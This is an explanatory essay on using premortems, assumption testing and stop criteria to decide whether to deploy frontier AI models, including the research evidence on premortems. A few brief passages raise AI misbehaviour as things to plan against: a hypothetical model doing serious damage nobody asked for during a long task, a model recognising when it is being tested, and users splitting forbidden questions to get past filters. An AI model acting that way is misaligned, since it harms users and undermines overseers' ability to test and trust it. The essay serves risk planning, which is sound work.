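# Premortems and stop criteria for deciding whether to deploy advanced AI

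## The decision to go ahead or stop, and three ways to prepare it

A go/no-go decision is a choice at a fixed point to proceed with a plan, delay it or stop it. Launch directors make one before a rocket lifts off, and drug companies make one before moving a medicine from a small trial to a large one. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, make several for each model and cannot reverse some of them.

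Planners, managers and medical statisticians have developed ways to prepare such decisions before the pressure to go ahead is strongest. In a premortem, a group assumes that its plan has failed and each member writes down why. In assumption-first testing, the group lists what must be true for the plan to work, then starts with the assumptions that take the least effort to test and would defeat the plan if false. A stop criterion is a condition, written in advance, under which the group will end or halt the plan.

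### Where the decision falls for an AI model

A model goes from training to use by the company's own staff, and from there to use by outsiders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sorts the company's precautions into the same phases, under the names research, internal deployment and external deployment. Training is itself a string of decisions, because a company can halt a run partway. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls for structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". (Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to how well it scores on tasks.)

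Outsiders know least about the step to internal use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that companies often use their newest systems internally first, and that some researchers suspect there are hardly any formal rules for deciding when to do so. For external release, a company can give access to a few selected customers, or run a staged release, in which growing groups of users get the model and the company decides again between stages. It can also let everyone use the model on the company's servers, or publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download and run.

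The company can reverse most of these steps. It can stop a training run and keep the last saved copy. It can also withdraw a model from its staff, as OpenAI reported doing in July 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests missed and that appeared in limited internal use. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had seen. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can restrict public access or switch it off. But nobody can recall published weights. Even if the developer deletes its download page, anyone with a copy can keep it and retrain it to remove its refusals.

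The ability to withdraw a model limits how long a mistake can continue, though it does not undo what people did with the model in the meantime. Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who now advises on decisions, treats this ability as a precondition for moving fast. Charter, a publication about work, quotes her advice that companies launching a rough first version to learn from it need "the ability to pull it back".

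### Two errors and a break-even probability

A company can wrongly go ahead with a release or wrongly stop one. The first error leaves more evidence, because a bad release produces victims, logs and headlines, while a good release that never happened leaves none. Inside the company, the loss from stopping can be more noticeable than the harm avoided, since staff feel the loss immediately and the harm stays hypothetical.

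The simplest way to weigh the errors is by expected value. Let B be the benefit if all goes well, H the harm if the release fails, and p the probability of failure. Count stopping as zero. Going ahead is then worth, on average,

(1 − p)B − pH.

This is above zero when B is greater than p(B + H), so the company should go only if

p < B/(B + H).

If B = 1 and H = 99, the threshold is 1/100, so the company should go ahead only if it puts the chance of failure below one percent. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratio matters. At half a percent, going ahead is worth 0.995 − 0.495 = 0.5. At two percent, it is worth 0.98 − 1.98 = −1, so the company should stop, even though it is 98 percent sure that the release would go well.

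If a company stops a hundred releases that each carry a two percent risk, about 98 of the stops will have been unnecessary in hindsight, even if each decision to stop was right. Duke, quoted in Charter, makes the same point about poker, where a good player has to "fold some hands that still might have won". So a single delay that looks needless, or a single release without incident, isn't good evidence of whether a company has the right level of caution.

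The formula treats p as a known number, which it never is. Suppose the company's testers are 90 percent confident that the protections work as intended, in which case the chance of failure is 0.2 percent. They allow a 10 percent chance that they have missed something important, in which case the chance of failure is 10 percent. Their best guess is well below the threshold, but their average, 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.18 percent, is above it, so the decision changes from go to stop. Most of the risk comes from the small chance that they are badly wrong. Testers can make this kind of error when elicitation is weak, meaning that they fail to bring out a model's full ability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI therefore asks companies to add a safety margin for weak elicitation, for protections that users get around and for abilities that improve after the assessment.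 Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave the margin out.

The formula also compares releasing now with never releasing, when the company could usually wait and learn more. In the same example, releasing now is worth −0.18 and stopping is worth 0. Suppose that a month of further tests would lose 0.1 of the benefit but show which of the two cases is true. There is a 90% chance that the tests show the good case and the company releases, for a value of 0.8; otherwise it stops. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62, far more than either alternative. But if the tests cannot tell the two cases apart, the company loses a month's benefit and learns nothing. Waiting is also a cautious choice only before release. After release, putting off the decision means keeping the model running, and Duke rightly objects to treating "I'm not ready to decide" as a neutral position.

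The threshold also depends on whose benefits and harms are counted. If the company would bear only 9 of the 99 units of harm, with strangers bearing the rest, its private threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. That is ten times the threshold when all the harm is counted, even if the company's arithmetic is correct. Counting the benefits to outsiders would raise the full threshold, but probably not enough to close the gap for the catastrophes that worry people most. Aviation deals with this problem by not letting companies set the threshold themselves. In the United States, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

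### What each method produces

A company has to estimate p itself and then act on the estimate, even when it is unwelcome. A premortem helps it work out how the release could fail, assumption-first testing provides evidence of how likely that is, and a stop criterion specifies the action to take in response.

The premortem comes from the psychologist Gary Klein and became widely known through his short magazine article, *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007). Just after a team has been briefed on a plan, the leader tells them that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, especially impolitic ones. In one session, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest faded when the chief executive retired. McDermott (2023) remembers Klein running a premortem at a project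 kickoff about twenty years earlier, so the practice is older than the article. Explaining a future event as if it had already happened is called prospective hindsight. Klein supports the method partly with experiments on prospective hindsight and partly with the claim that people who would never criticise a plan will happily explain its failure.

Assumption-first testing has a military precursor and a commercial one. RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, which was trying to plan its doctrine up to thirty years ahead and found that extrapolating trends did not work in very uncertain times. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's current plans or operations, and counts it as important if its negation would change them significantly.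 Dewar's later book of the same name (2002) focuses on assumptions that are both "load-bearing" and vulnerable. In its example of a dinner for two, the plan always depends on the guest being free, but that assumption is shaky for a first date and fairly safe for a spouse's birthday.

The commercial version began when Rita McGrath, a business professor, collected failed corporate ventures that had each lost at least 50 million dollars. She and Ian MacMillan noticed that the planners had kept treating untested assumptions as facts. Their paper *Discovery-Driven Planning* (1995) opens with the Walt Disney Company, whose 1992 move into Europe with a theme park had lost more than a billion dollars by 1994, and then discusses Federal Express, which spent 600 million dollars on a fax product before dropping it. According to *A Refresher on Discovery-Driven Planning* (2017), their remedy is to learn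 as much as possible as cheaply as possible, with checkpoints just before the company commits more time and money. RAND's planners mostly watch their assumptions and prepare for them to break, because nobody in 1990 could run an experiment on the world of 2020. An AI company can test much of what it assumes about its own protections right away.

Stop criteria come from several fields. In the 1980s Robert Cooper developed the stage-gate system for new products, which he described in *Stage-gate systems* (Cooper, 1990). It divides a project into stages with a gate before each, where senior managers compare results with agreed criteria and then let the project through, send it back for more work or kill it. KTN's guide to the method, *Stage-Gate*, gives the example of requiring that the market be expected to grow by at least 6 percent a year. Clinical trials use a stricter form, in which statisticians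 specify in advance what result at an interim analysis (a look at the data before the trial is complete) would justify ending the trial.

Stop criteria are popularly called kill criteria, a name that owes much to Duke's *Quit* (2022). Duke advises people to imagine at the outset what they might later learn that would make the project not worth pursuing, write it down, and commit to walking away if they see it. Each criterion, Duke says, should combine a "state" and a "date", meaning a measurable condition and a deadline. Setting criteria early is meant to counter escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course because of what has already gone into it. A stop criterion differs from a tripwire, which is a condition written in advance that triggers a review and leaves the outcome open. The "signposts" in Dewar's method, which show planners that an assumption is weakening,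 are mostly tripwires.

The methods work best in sequence. In a premortem at a company preparing to release a model that knows a good deal of dangerous biology, someone might write that users got past the filters by splitting one forbidden question into twenty innocent ones. This exposes the assumption that the filters can recognise a question asked in pieces, and the company can give outside testers two weeks to prove it wrong. Before they start, the company writes down that if they extract a complete answer in that time, it will not release the model until the filters have changed and a new team has failed to extract one. Duke explicitly recommends the first part of this sequence, using a premortem to find kill criteria. But the sequence can fail at any step. For example, "Interest faded when the chief executive retired" is a valid cause of failure, but it is hard to think of a test a team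 could run on it before launch.

### The vocabulary of AI companies

Some AI companies publish a safety framework, a policy on which model abilities call for which protections. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with one in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of them had included conditions for halting a deployment. Companies revise these policies often; Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. GovAI observes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the frameworks began as voluntary promises and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them.

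A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards, meaning filters, monitoring, security against theft and anything else that keeps a capable model from causing harm. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer normally has to stop only if the safeguards are not good enough, so the hard question is what counts as good enough and who decides.

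A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other safety-critical industries have long relied on safety cases. OpenAI describes them as an "aspirational north star" for its training runs and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Ziosi and colleagues are more doubtful, because a safety case cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, and a long document may create a false sense of safety.

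### Decisions or documents

A team can use any of the three methods without letting it affect the decision. It can hold a premortem, list forty causes of failure and still launch on the planned date. Rita McGrath warns in *A Refresher on Discovery-Driven Planning* that without a willingness to be wrong, the exercise becomes "Kabuki theater". The management scholar Clayton Christensen criticized stage-gate reviews in a 2008 article, an extract of which appears in McGrath (2008). He argued that project teams know how good the numbers must look to win funding, so they revise their assumptions to match. An AI company's staff also know what result a release requires, so they could do the same.

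The inventors of premortems, assumption tests and stop criteria have not proved that these methods improve decisions, and some admit it. Dewar and colleagues wrote in 1993 that nothing done in the short term can "prove" the worth of a planning method, and they proposed asking instead whether planners find it useful. They judged their own method a success by that measure. The measure is weak, because planners might also find a method useful if it only reassured them and produced documents. Better evidence would be a decision that the method changed for the better. Making companies stop more often is not enough, since that could replace mistaken deployments with mistaken stops.

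## Running a premortem, and what experiments have found

A premortem takes between half an hour and half a day and costs almost nothing, which helps explain why the US military, the National Weather Service and the nuclear industry have adopted it. Researchers have run about a dozen experiments on it or on the idea behind it. Most measured how people felt about a plan, and very few looked at what happened when someone carried it out.

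### The procedure

Klein's 2007 article gives only an outline. A US National Weather Service (NWS) staff handout, *The Pre-Mortem*, adapts a fuller version from Klein's 2003 book. The most detailed instructions are in EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017). EFCOG is an association of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, and its report draws on almost eight years of premortems at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. Together, the three versions give six steps.

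1. Brief everyone on the plan. At Savannah River a senior member of the project does this, and continues past construction into the start of operations, because some weaknesses appear only in use. For an AI release, the briefing should cover the weeks after launch, including who reads the monitoring alerts and who can switch the model off at night.

2. Announce that the plan has failed. In the NWS version, the leader looks into a crystal ball and sees a complete and embarrassing disaster, but the ball is too cheap to show the cause. The silliness has a purpose. Klein thinks that when people ask what could go wrong, they still assume without noticing that the plan will work, and this limits what occurs to them.

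3. Have everyone write down reasons, alone and in silence. NWS allows three minutes. Savannah River allows up to twenty, and the facilitator moves on once fewer than a fifth of the team are still writing. Silence stops the most talkative people from setting the topic, and writing gets around the reluctance to object in public. McDermott saw Klein demonstrate this reluctance at a class in 2022. Klein gave the participants time to review an agenda with some oddities in it and asked for comments, and nobody had any. When Klein asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands shot up.

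4. Go around the room, taking one new reason from each person until every list is empty. If the first person read out a whole list, it might use up everyone else's reasons. Klein has the project manager start. McKinsey's *Premortems* describes a technology company whose project leader also went first, to show the others that the meeting was for honest disclosure. A leader who speaks first would normally steer a discussion, but here the others have already written their lists.

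5. Rank the reasons. Klein's article leaves this step out and simply has the project manager review the list afterwards. The 2003 version has the team deal with the two or three most worrying items at once and hold another meeting for the rest. At Savannah River each person gets the same small number of sticky notes, say three, and puts them on the risks that seem most worrying.

6. Revise the plan, and keep the list. McDermott recommends giving participants two minutes to write down what they themselves could do to make a fiasco less likely. NWS has teams reread the list every three or four months to notice problems that are starting to appear. That is too slow for an AI model, and a company would do better to reread it before each stage of a staged release.

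The vote in step 5 measures how many people are worried, so a danger that only one specialist understands will get only one vote. This may not matter much for a construction project, but for a release whose worst outcomes are catastrophic, the company should look separately at every item that even one well-informed person put first.

Klein's best example of a successful session comes from a project to give military planners new algorithms for air campaigns. In the premortem, a team member who had stayed silent through a long kickoff meeting said that one algorithm would not easily fit on the laptops used in the field and would take hours to run when users needed quick answers. The developers had already built a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Neither the problem nor the shortcut had come up in the kickoff meeting.

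### When to hold it, and with whom

A team can hold a premortem once it has a plan detailed enough to criticise. EFCOG advises holding it early, when pointing out a risk sounds less like accusing a colleague, but late enough that people know what they are talking about. The Alliance for Decision Education warns that a team close to a deadline tends to avoid hard truths to keep moving.

Practitioners disagree about whether to run the premortem before or after the decision to go ahead. Koller and Lovallo, who write about corporate strategy, put it after. They see a premortem as a way to reduce a project's risks, not to reopen the choice, and say this "changes the incentives for people". If the project is still in question, its supporters have a reason to keep quiet about problems and its opponents have a reason to exaggerate them. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, imagine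 an opponent inside government telling the secretary that a strategy is obviously flawed because the team found a dozen major problems in an hour. The team would find that many in any plan, because the exercise is to look for problems.

But a premortem that cannot change the decision is of limited use to someone deciding whether to release a model. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, describes a version in which the team starts planning again if it finds an obstacle it cannot overcome. The team member with the laptop problem also argued that the project was impractical without a workaround. A reasonable compromise is to hold the session while release is the working plan but before anyone has announced a date. The leader can tell participants beforehand that the list will go to the decision-makers as questions to answer, and that its length will not count for or against release.

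EFCOG invites the project team and people with a large stake in the result to the premortem, and suggests adding a "wild card", someone with broad experience and no direct connection to the project. For an AI release, the group should include the people who tested the model for dangerous abilities, those who built the safeguards, and someone from the support staff who reads users' complaints. The wild card could be a security tester hired to break into computer systems. Koller and Lovallo say neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run the session, which seems wise when both have publicly promised the product.

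A premortem does not replace a red team, a group assigned to attack the plan or, in AI, the model. NWS points out that red teams are outsiders and expensive, so they rarely meet repeatedly. The insiders in a premortem know things that a red team would need months to find out, such as which test someone rushed.

### Which failure to assume

In the *Premortem Tool* (2018) from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, the team describes the failure before looking for its causes. This matters for AI because a release can fail in very different ways, and a team that pictures a public relations disaster will list different causes from one that pictures a stolen model.

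It makes sense to start with Klein's open prompt, since a more specific one directs attention to some causes and away from others. After that, the facilitator can give each of the following to the whole group or to a part of it:

- Six months after release, an outside laboratory shows that the model can do something dangerous that our tests found it could not do. Why were the dangerous-ability tests wrong?
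- The safeguards passed every check. Three weeks after launch, people are using the model for exactly what the safeguards were supposed to prevent. How did they get past them, and why did we take so long to notice?
- While working on a long task for a customer, the model did serious damage that nobody had asked for. What had we given it access to, and which earlier warning had we explained away?
- Our monitoring picked up the problem in the first week, and in the fifth week the model was still running. Why did nobody switch it off?

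The last prompt is likely to be the most uncomfortable, because the answers are about colleagues and managers.

All four prompts concern releases that should not have happened. Klein's "Double-Barreled" approach, described in ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems*, also addresses the opposite error by weighing the risks of a plan against those of inaction. An AI company could add a prompt in which it held the model back for four months and later concluded that the delay had been a mistake. In Farnam Street's version, half the team explains a disaster, the other half explains a great success, and the team uses both sets of reasons to improve the plan. Explaining success can reveal conditions that everyone had taken for granted, but the experiments suggest that imagining success leaves people more confident than imagining failure does.

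### The 30 percent claim

Almost everyone who recommends premortems repeats the same figure, 30%. Klein's article states that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", and credits this to 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. EFCOG's report cites Klein's article for an improvement of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks.

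Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked people to explain events, and varied whether the outcome was certain and whether it lay in the past or the future. As the online chapter *The premortem* explains, people who imagined that the event had certainly occurred gave about 30 percent more reasons, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. The study therefore did not measure anyone's ability to identify reasons correctly, and Klein added the word "correctly" himself. To justify it, someone would have to collect explanations before the events happened and then compare them with the actual causes.

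The experiment also casts doubt on the usual account of why the method works. Certainty about the outcome had more influence than the time frame. People wrote longer explanations, with more specific episodes, when they treated the outcome as settled, whether it was past or future. So the "hindsight" in prospective hindsight probably matters less than the name suggests. A facilitator can drop the crystal ball and the imaginary date, but should still say "the release failed" rather than "suppose the release ran into trouble".

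Thirty percent more reasons may not improve a decision. If a team lists thirteen reasons instead of ten but has time to deal with only three, it gains only if one of the extra reasons is among the three most important. Pushing people for very long lists could also backfire. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, so someone who struggles to find a twelfth way for the plan to fail may conclude that the plan is fairly safe. This is a good reason to keep the writing period short.

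The size of the premortem's advantage also depends on the method it is compared with. Madeline Peabody's master's thesis (2017) compared it with asking people for a worst-case scenario. Among 72 people who evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons they produced. In a later experiment with 82 people and a complex, unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more. In both experiments the two methods led people to different kinds of reasons, so a team with an hour to spare might benefit from using both.

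### Confidence and calibration

The best-supported effect of a premortem is that it makes people less confident in a plan. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic and divided them among five conditions, including a premortem, listing pros and cons, and listing only cons. The premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either list. Klein devised the premortem, so replications by other researchers are especially valuable.

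Two posters from meetings of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, in 2020 and 2021, provide some evidence. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott gave 53 students a plan for making a university's users change their email passwords within five days of a security breach. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded (a "promortem"), and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two. The effect was large, at about 0.8 standard deviations, but the estimate is rough because there were so few students. Veinott worked on this study too.

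In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference between doing a premortem alone and doing one in a group. They read this as a sign that working in a group did no harm. But a study of that size would reliably detect only a difference of almost 0.9 standard deviations, so it leaves room for groups to be considerably better or worse. (The test statistic and the p-value on the poster do not match, probably because of a missing zero, but the result is far from significant either way.)

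*Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports the largest experiments. Duke is the same Annie Duke who recommends premortems for finding kill criteria. They recruited 2,345 people online for three preregistered studies and a small pilot. Participants predicted results in the NBA basketball playoffs (937 people) or in fantasy football (708), set themselves a health goal (615), or tried to solve anagrams (85). After making a prediction or setting a goal, they listed at least two reasons for a bad outcome (the premortem), a good outcome (a "preparade"), or an outcome the researchers did not specify (a "preflection"). A control group listed no reasons. Each study used only three of these four conditions. The premortem again lowered confidence, most clearly compared with the preparade.

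A fall in confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. Researchers call people well calibrated if events they give a 90 percent chance happen about 90 percent of the time. Under the one percent threshold from the earlier example, a premortem that lowers a company's confidence in a release from 99.5 percent to 98 percent changes the decision from go to stop. Stopping is right if the true chance of failure is 3 percent, but a mistake if it is half a percent. The flu and password experiments don't show whether the lower confidence was more accurate, because nobody carried out the plans. Planners are overconfident often enough that lowering their confidence will usually help, but a cautious team that holds a premortem before every decision could become underconfident.

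The list also can't be used to estimate the probability of failure, because the exercise assumes failure. At most, it shows how the failures might be divided among their causes. If the team thinks 40 percent of failures would begin with the filters, the filters contribute 0.4 percentage points to a total risk of 1 percent, or 4 points to a total risk of 10 percent, and nothing in the session helps to decide between these totals. Participants should therefore write down their own estimates of the chance of failure before and after the session. If their estimates change a lot, they should explain what they learned.

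Veinott and colleagues also found that confidence recovered when the students wrote solutions to the problems they had listed, and that it rose most in the premortem group. This is encouraging if the solutions are good, but the students had only written them down. A company's staff may also become more confident after merely writing "improve the filters" on a whiteboard, so they should make the second estimate before discussing solutions and a third after somebody has built and tested them.

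### Better plans and better results

Gallop came closer to testing whether people find the right risks, in a dissertation that became a 2016 article with two colleagues. Gallop randomly divided 101 experienced program managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior faculty then scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams found significantly more risks that the panel rated both creative and plausible, and they proposed better changes to the plan.

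The scenario came from a real project, so the panel also knew what had gone wrong and what the original planners had missed. Premortem teams were better at finding these overlooked dangers. This is the closest any of the experiments comes to supporting the word "correctly". But this result comes from a single historical case, and because participants worked in teams, the effective sample size is between 17 and 25.

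EFCOG's figures come from real projects but have no comparison group. Across 39 premortems at Savannah River, each lasting about three hours, teams identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session. For the projects that went on to compile a full risk register, 313 of the 425 risks in the registers, or 74 percent, came from the premortem. EFCOG concludes that the method finds risks far more efficiently than others, but the premortem always came first, so its total includes every obvious risk that any method would have found. Teams found the other 112 risks later by going through the project activity by activity, and these were about as serious as the ones from the premortem. An AI company should expect similar gaps and follow its premortem with a systematic review of each part of the release.

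Only one of the experiments measured how well people carried out a plan after a premortem. Army cadets at Michigan Technological University worked in small teams on six unfamiliar challenges on a field course. Each team used a short premortem for half the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. *Premortem light* (2016), an early presentation, reports 48 cadets, and Peabody's thesis reports 52. With the premortem, teams made fewer errors, were less likely to fixate on an approach that was not working, and took no longer overall. Comparing each team with itself strengthens the design, but there were probably only a dozen or so teams, and they almost certainly knew which method they were using. The tasks were also short, with quick feedback and frequent small errors, whereas the errors that most worry an AI company are rare, slow to appear and very large.

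Gandhi and colleagues found less encouraging results. After listing their reasons, participants could act to improve their chances, for example by doing more research or changing their prediction. Those who had done a premortem were no more likely to act than the others. Participants worked alone online with little at stake, and a team with a manager who assigns tasks may well behave differently. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will act because they feel less confident.

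There is fairly strong evidence that a premortem lowers confidence, and reasonable evidence that it produces more reasons. Single studies suggest that it improves the quality of the risks people identify and the plans they make, and one small field trial suggests that it improves results. None of these experiments tested whether it helps groups choose better between going ahead and stopping.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

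An older way to bring out objections is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the plan. Experiments on this predate Klein's article and measured the quality of decisions more directly. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared groups that used a devil's advocate, groups that debated two opposing plans, and groups that sought consensus. The first two kinds of group made better recommendations and examined their assumptions better, but the consensus groups were happier with the process and more willing to accept the result. Charles Schwenk's meta-analysis of laboratory studies (1990) found that decision-makers did better with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone.

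In an experiment published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups containing a person who really disagreed with groups containing a devil's advocate, who played the role in one of three ways. Groups with a real dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any version of the devil's advocate. In related work, they found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of new arguments for the view they already held. This may be because a group can listen politely to someone who is playing a part and feel that it has considered the other side.

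A premortem is also a kind of role-play, so this finding could count against it. But no single person has to play the opponent, and nobody has to invent an objection. Someone with a genuine worry can present it as an answer to the leader's question, as the team member with the laptop problem did. If premortems work by making real dissent safer to voice, they should help most in teams where people have doubts they are afraid to raise, and least in teams where people speak freely or really do agree. No experiment seems to have tested this directly. The same reasoning suggests that a company whose staff have already objected to a release should hear those objections in full, rather than give the objectors two minutes to write them down along with everyone else.

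### How premortems go wrong

Klein wrote *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid* (2019) with two former investors, Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, because he was worried about misuse of the premortem in finance. The title reflects their opinion of how Wall Street uses the method. The three also discuss the problem in Capital Allocators' podcast episode *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*. The method could weaken in an investment firm if an analyst who wants a purchase approved adds a page headed "premortem" to the proposal, listing a recession and a rise in interest rates. Nobody would have assumed that the investment failed, and the only author would be the person with the most to gain from approval.

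An AI company can make the same mistake by having the release team fill in a template. The mistake usually shows in the wording. People who have accepted the premise write that the filters missed something, while people who have not write that the filters might miss something under certain conditions. Another sign is a list on which every item already has a solution. According to NWS's handout, ordinary problem analysis often comes with an unspoken message that no one should find a showstopper. A leader who has promised a launch date can easily send the same message in a premortem.

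Reasons can also be too vague. McDermott tells participants to go beyond "budget, time, or management", because such answers fit any project. On an AI team, the equivalents would be "misuse" and "insufficient testing". The facilitator should keep asking until the answer names a specific test or group of users, because nobody can check a vaguer answer.

Gandhi and colleagues also found that people who imagined their own failure tended to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, more than their own skill or effort. This is often accurate for a basketball prediction, but at an AI company it would produce a list full of ingenious attackers, hostile states and reckless competitors, with hardly anything about the company's own choices. A simple but untested remedy is to ask, for each outside cause, what the company did or failed to do that allowed it to matter. For instance,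 if a hostile state stole the model, someone may have decided to postpone a security upgrade.

Even a premortem that works well can cause trouble afterwards. Besides opponents who use the list as a weapon, Miller and Rosenblum warn of leaks to the press or Congress, and of participants who use the exercise to water down a plan or delay it in a futile effort to remove all risk. A sign of this last problem is a growing list of required fixes that nobody ranks. Miller and Rosenblum found premortems very useful in reviewing defence strategies, and they dealt with these dangers by holding the sessions quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record.

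An AI company's lawyers would probably like that solution, but without a record, nobody can reread the list before the next stage of the release, and a manager can later claim that no one foresaw the problem. A better compromise is to record the reasons without the names of the people who gave them, and to restrict who can read the list until the release is over. The company could then compare the list with what went wrong. After ten or twenty releases, it would know how often its premortems had identified the right causes, which the 1989 experiment did not measure.

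## Finding the assumptions behind a release and testing the weakest first

A company can turn each cause of failure from a premortem into an assumption to test, but this covers only the causes that participants thought of. RAND's assumption-based planning starts from the written plan, so it can also reveal assumptions that nobody was worried about.

### Finding what the plan depends on

The method has five steps. Planners identify the important assumptions, then work out which could fail within the period the plan covers. For each one that could, they choose signposts to watch, shaping actions that make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions that prepare for its failure.

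Dewar and colleagues find assumptions by taking each statement about what the organisation will do and asking what the world must be like for that to make sense. The most useful statements are those that express a choice. A reader can infer something about the expected war from "we will stress offensive operations", but nothing from "we will produce the highest quality soldiers", because no army would plan to produce the worst. In a plan for an AI release, "we will release responsibly" rests on no assumption that anyone could check, but "two people will review alerts overnight" is a choice that makes sense only if two people can keep up with the alerts.

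When the RAND team looked for the assumptions behind a draft of the US Army's future doctrine, they found 23, of which the doctrine's writers had stated 15. Among the examples RAND printed, only the unstated ones were arguably important, such as the assumption that American long-range weapons would work well. Looking for unstated assumptions is therefore more useful than writing down the ones a team already knows about.

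RAND also counts many apparent facts as assumptions. "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" is one, because somebody inferred the number from indirect measurements. By the same standard, "the model cannot help design a pathogen" remains an assumption even after the model has failed every test of that ability.

Outsiders can help find missing assumptions. Dewar suggests showing them the list with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which tempts a fresh reader to add something obvious. In late 2000 his team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so. The RAND report also recommends that leaders approve any decision to drop an important assumption from the list. At an AI company,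 this would stop an engineer from quietly deleting an assumption because there is no time in the schedule to test it.

Whether an assumption is vulnerable depends on how long it has to hold. A company that hosts its own model might need its filters to work for six months, until it replaces the model. If the company publishes the weights, its assumptions about misuse have to hold indefinitely. The RAND report points out that every assumption is vulnerable if there is no time limit.

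Dewar illustrates shaping and hedging with an unreliable car. Taking it to the garage before a dinner date is shaping, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is hedging. For an AI company that relies on its filters, paying outsiders to attack them and then fixing the holes is shaping. Building a way to switch off one risky feature without withdrawing the whole model is hedging. A signpost that the filters are failing could be a working bypass posted on a public forum. RAND warns that signposts must be unambiguous and must not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead. That warning was about foreign enemies, but it also applies to a model that can recognise when someone is testing it.

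Discovery-driven planning finds assumptions by working backward from a goal. McGrath starts by defining success a few years after launch, such as a level of profit, then works out what sales and costs would produce it. An AI company can work backward from an acceptable level of risk. Suppose it will release a model only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 percent. It estimates a 5 percent chance that its testers missed a dangerous ability and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if they did. Together these add 0.5 percentage points of risk, half the limit, so the company needs either better evidence about the model's abilities or a way to make a missed ability less dangerous.

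### Which test to run first

If a release depends on several assumptions and the failure of any one would end the plan, the company should test them in increasing order of the test's cost divided by the assumption's probability of failure. This order keeps the cost of learning as low as possible.

To prove it, take two tests that are next to each other in the schedule. Test A costs a and fails with probability f. Test B costs b and fails with probability g. If A goes first, the company always pays for A but pays for B only if A passes, so the expected cost of the pair is

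a + (1 − f)b.

If B goes first, the expected cost is

b + (1 − g)a.

A first is cheaper when fb is greater than ga, which is the same as

a/f < b/g.

Swapping the two tests doesn't change the expected cost of the others, because the company has already paid for the earlier tests and reaches the later ones with probability (1 − f)(1 − g) in either order. Any schedule that breaks the rule contains at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and swapping that pair makes the schedule cheaper. Repeating these swaps eventually puts all the tests in order of their ratios, so no other order can be cheaper.

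Suppose a company has three tests to run:

| Test | Days of work | Chance of failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders try to get past the filters | 10 | 40% | 25 |
| A team looks for hidden dangerous abilities by retraining the model | 40 | 50% | 80 |
| Staff repeat the standard refusal tests that every earlier version passed | 8 | 2% | 400 |

In this order, the tests take an expected 10 + 0.6 × 40 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 8 = 36.4 days of work. Running them from shortest to longest would take an expected 41.3 days, and from most to least likely to fail, 47.4. If all three assumptions hold, the company spends 58 days whatever the order, so the rule saves effort only on releases that fail a test, and it doesn't justify skipping the tests at the end.

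The proof requires the tests to be independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chance of failing another. AI tests are often not independent. If testers have not brought out the model's full ability, they may get past the filters, receive a poor answer and conclude that the filters do not matter much. The company may therefore have to test for hidden abilities first, even though that test has a higher ratio.

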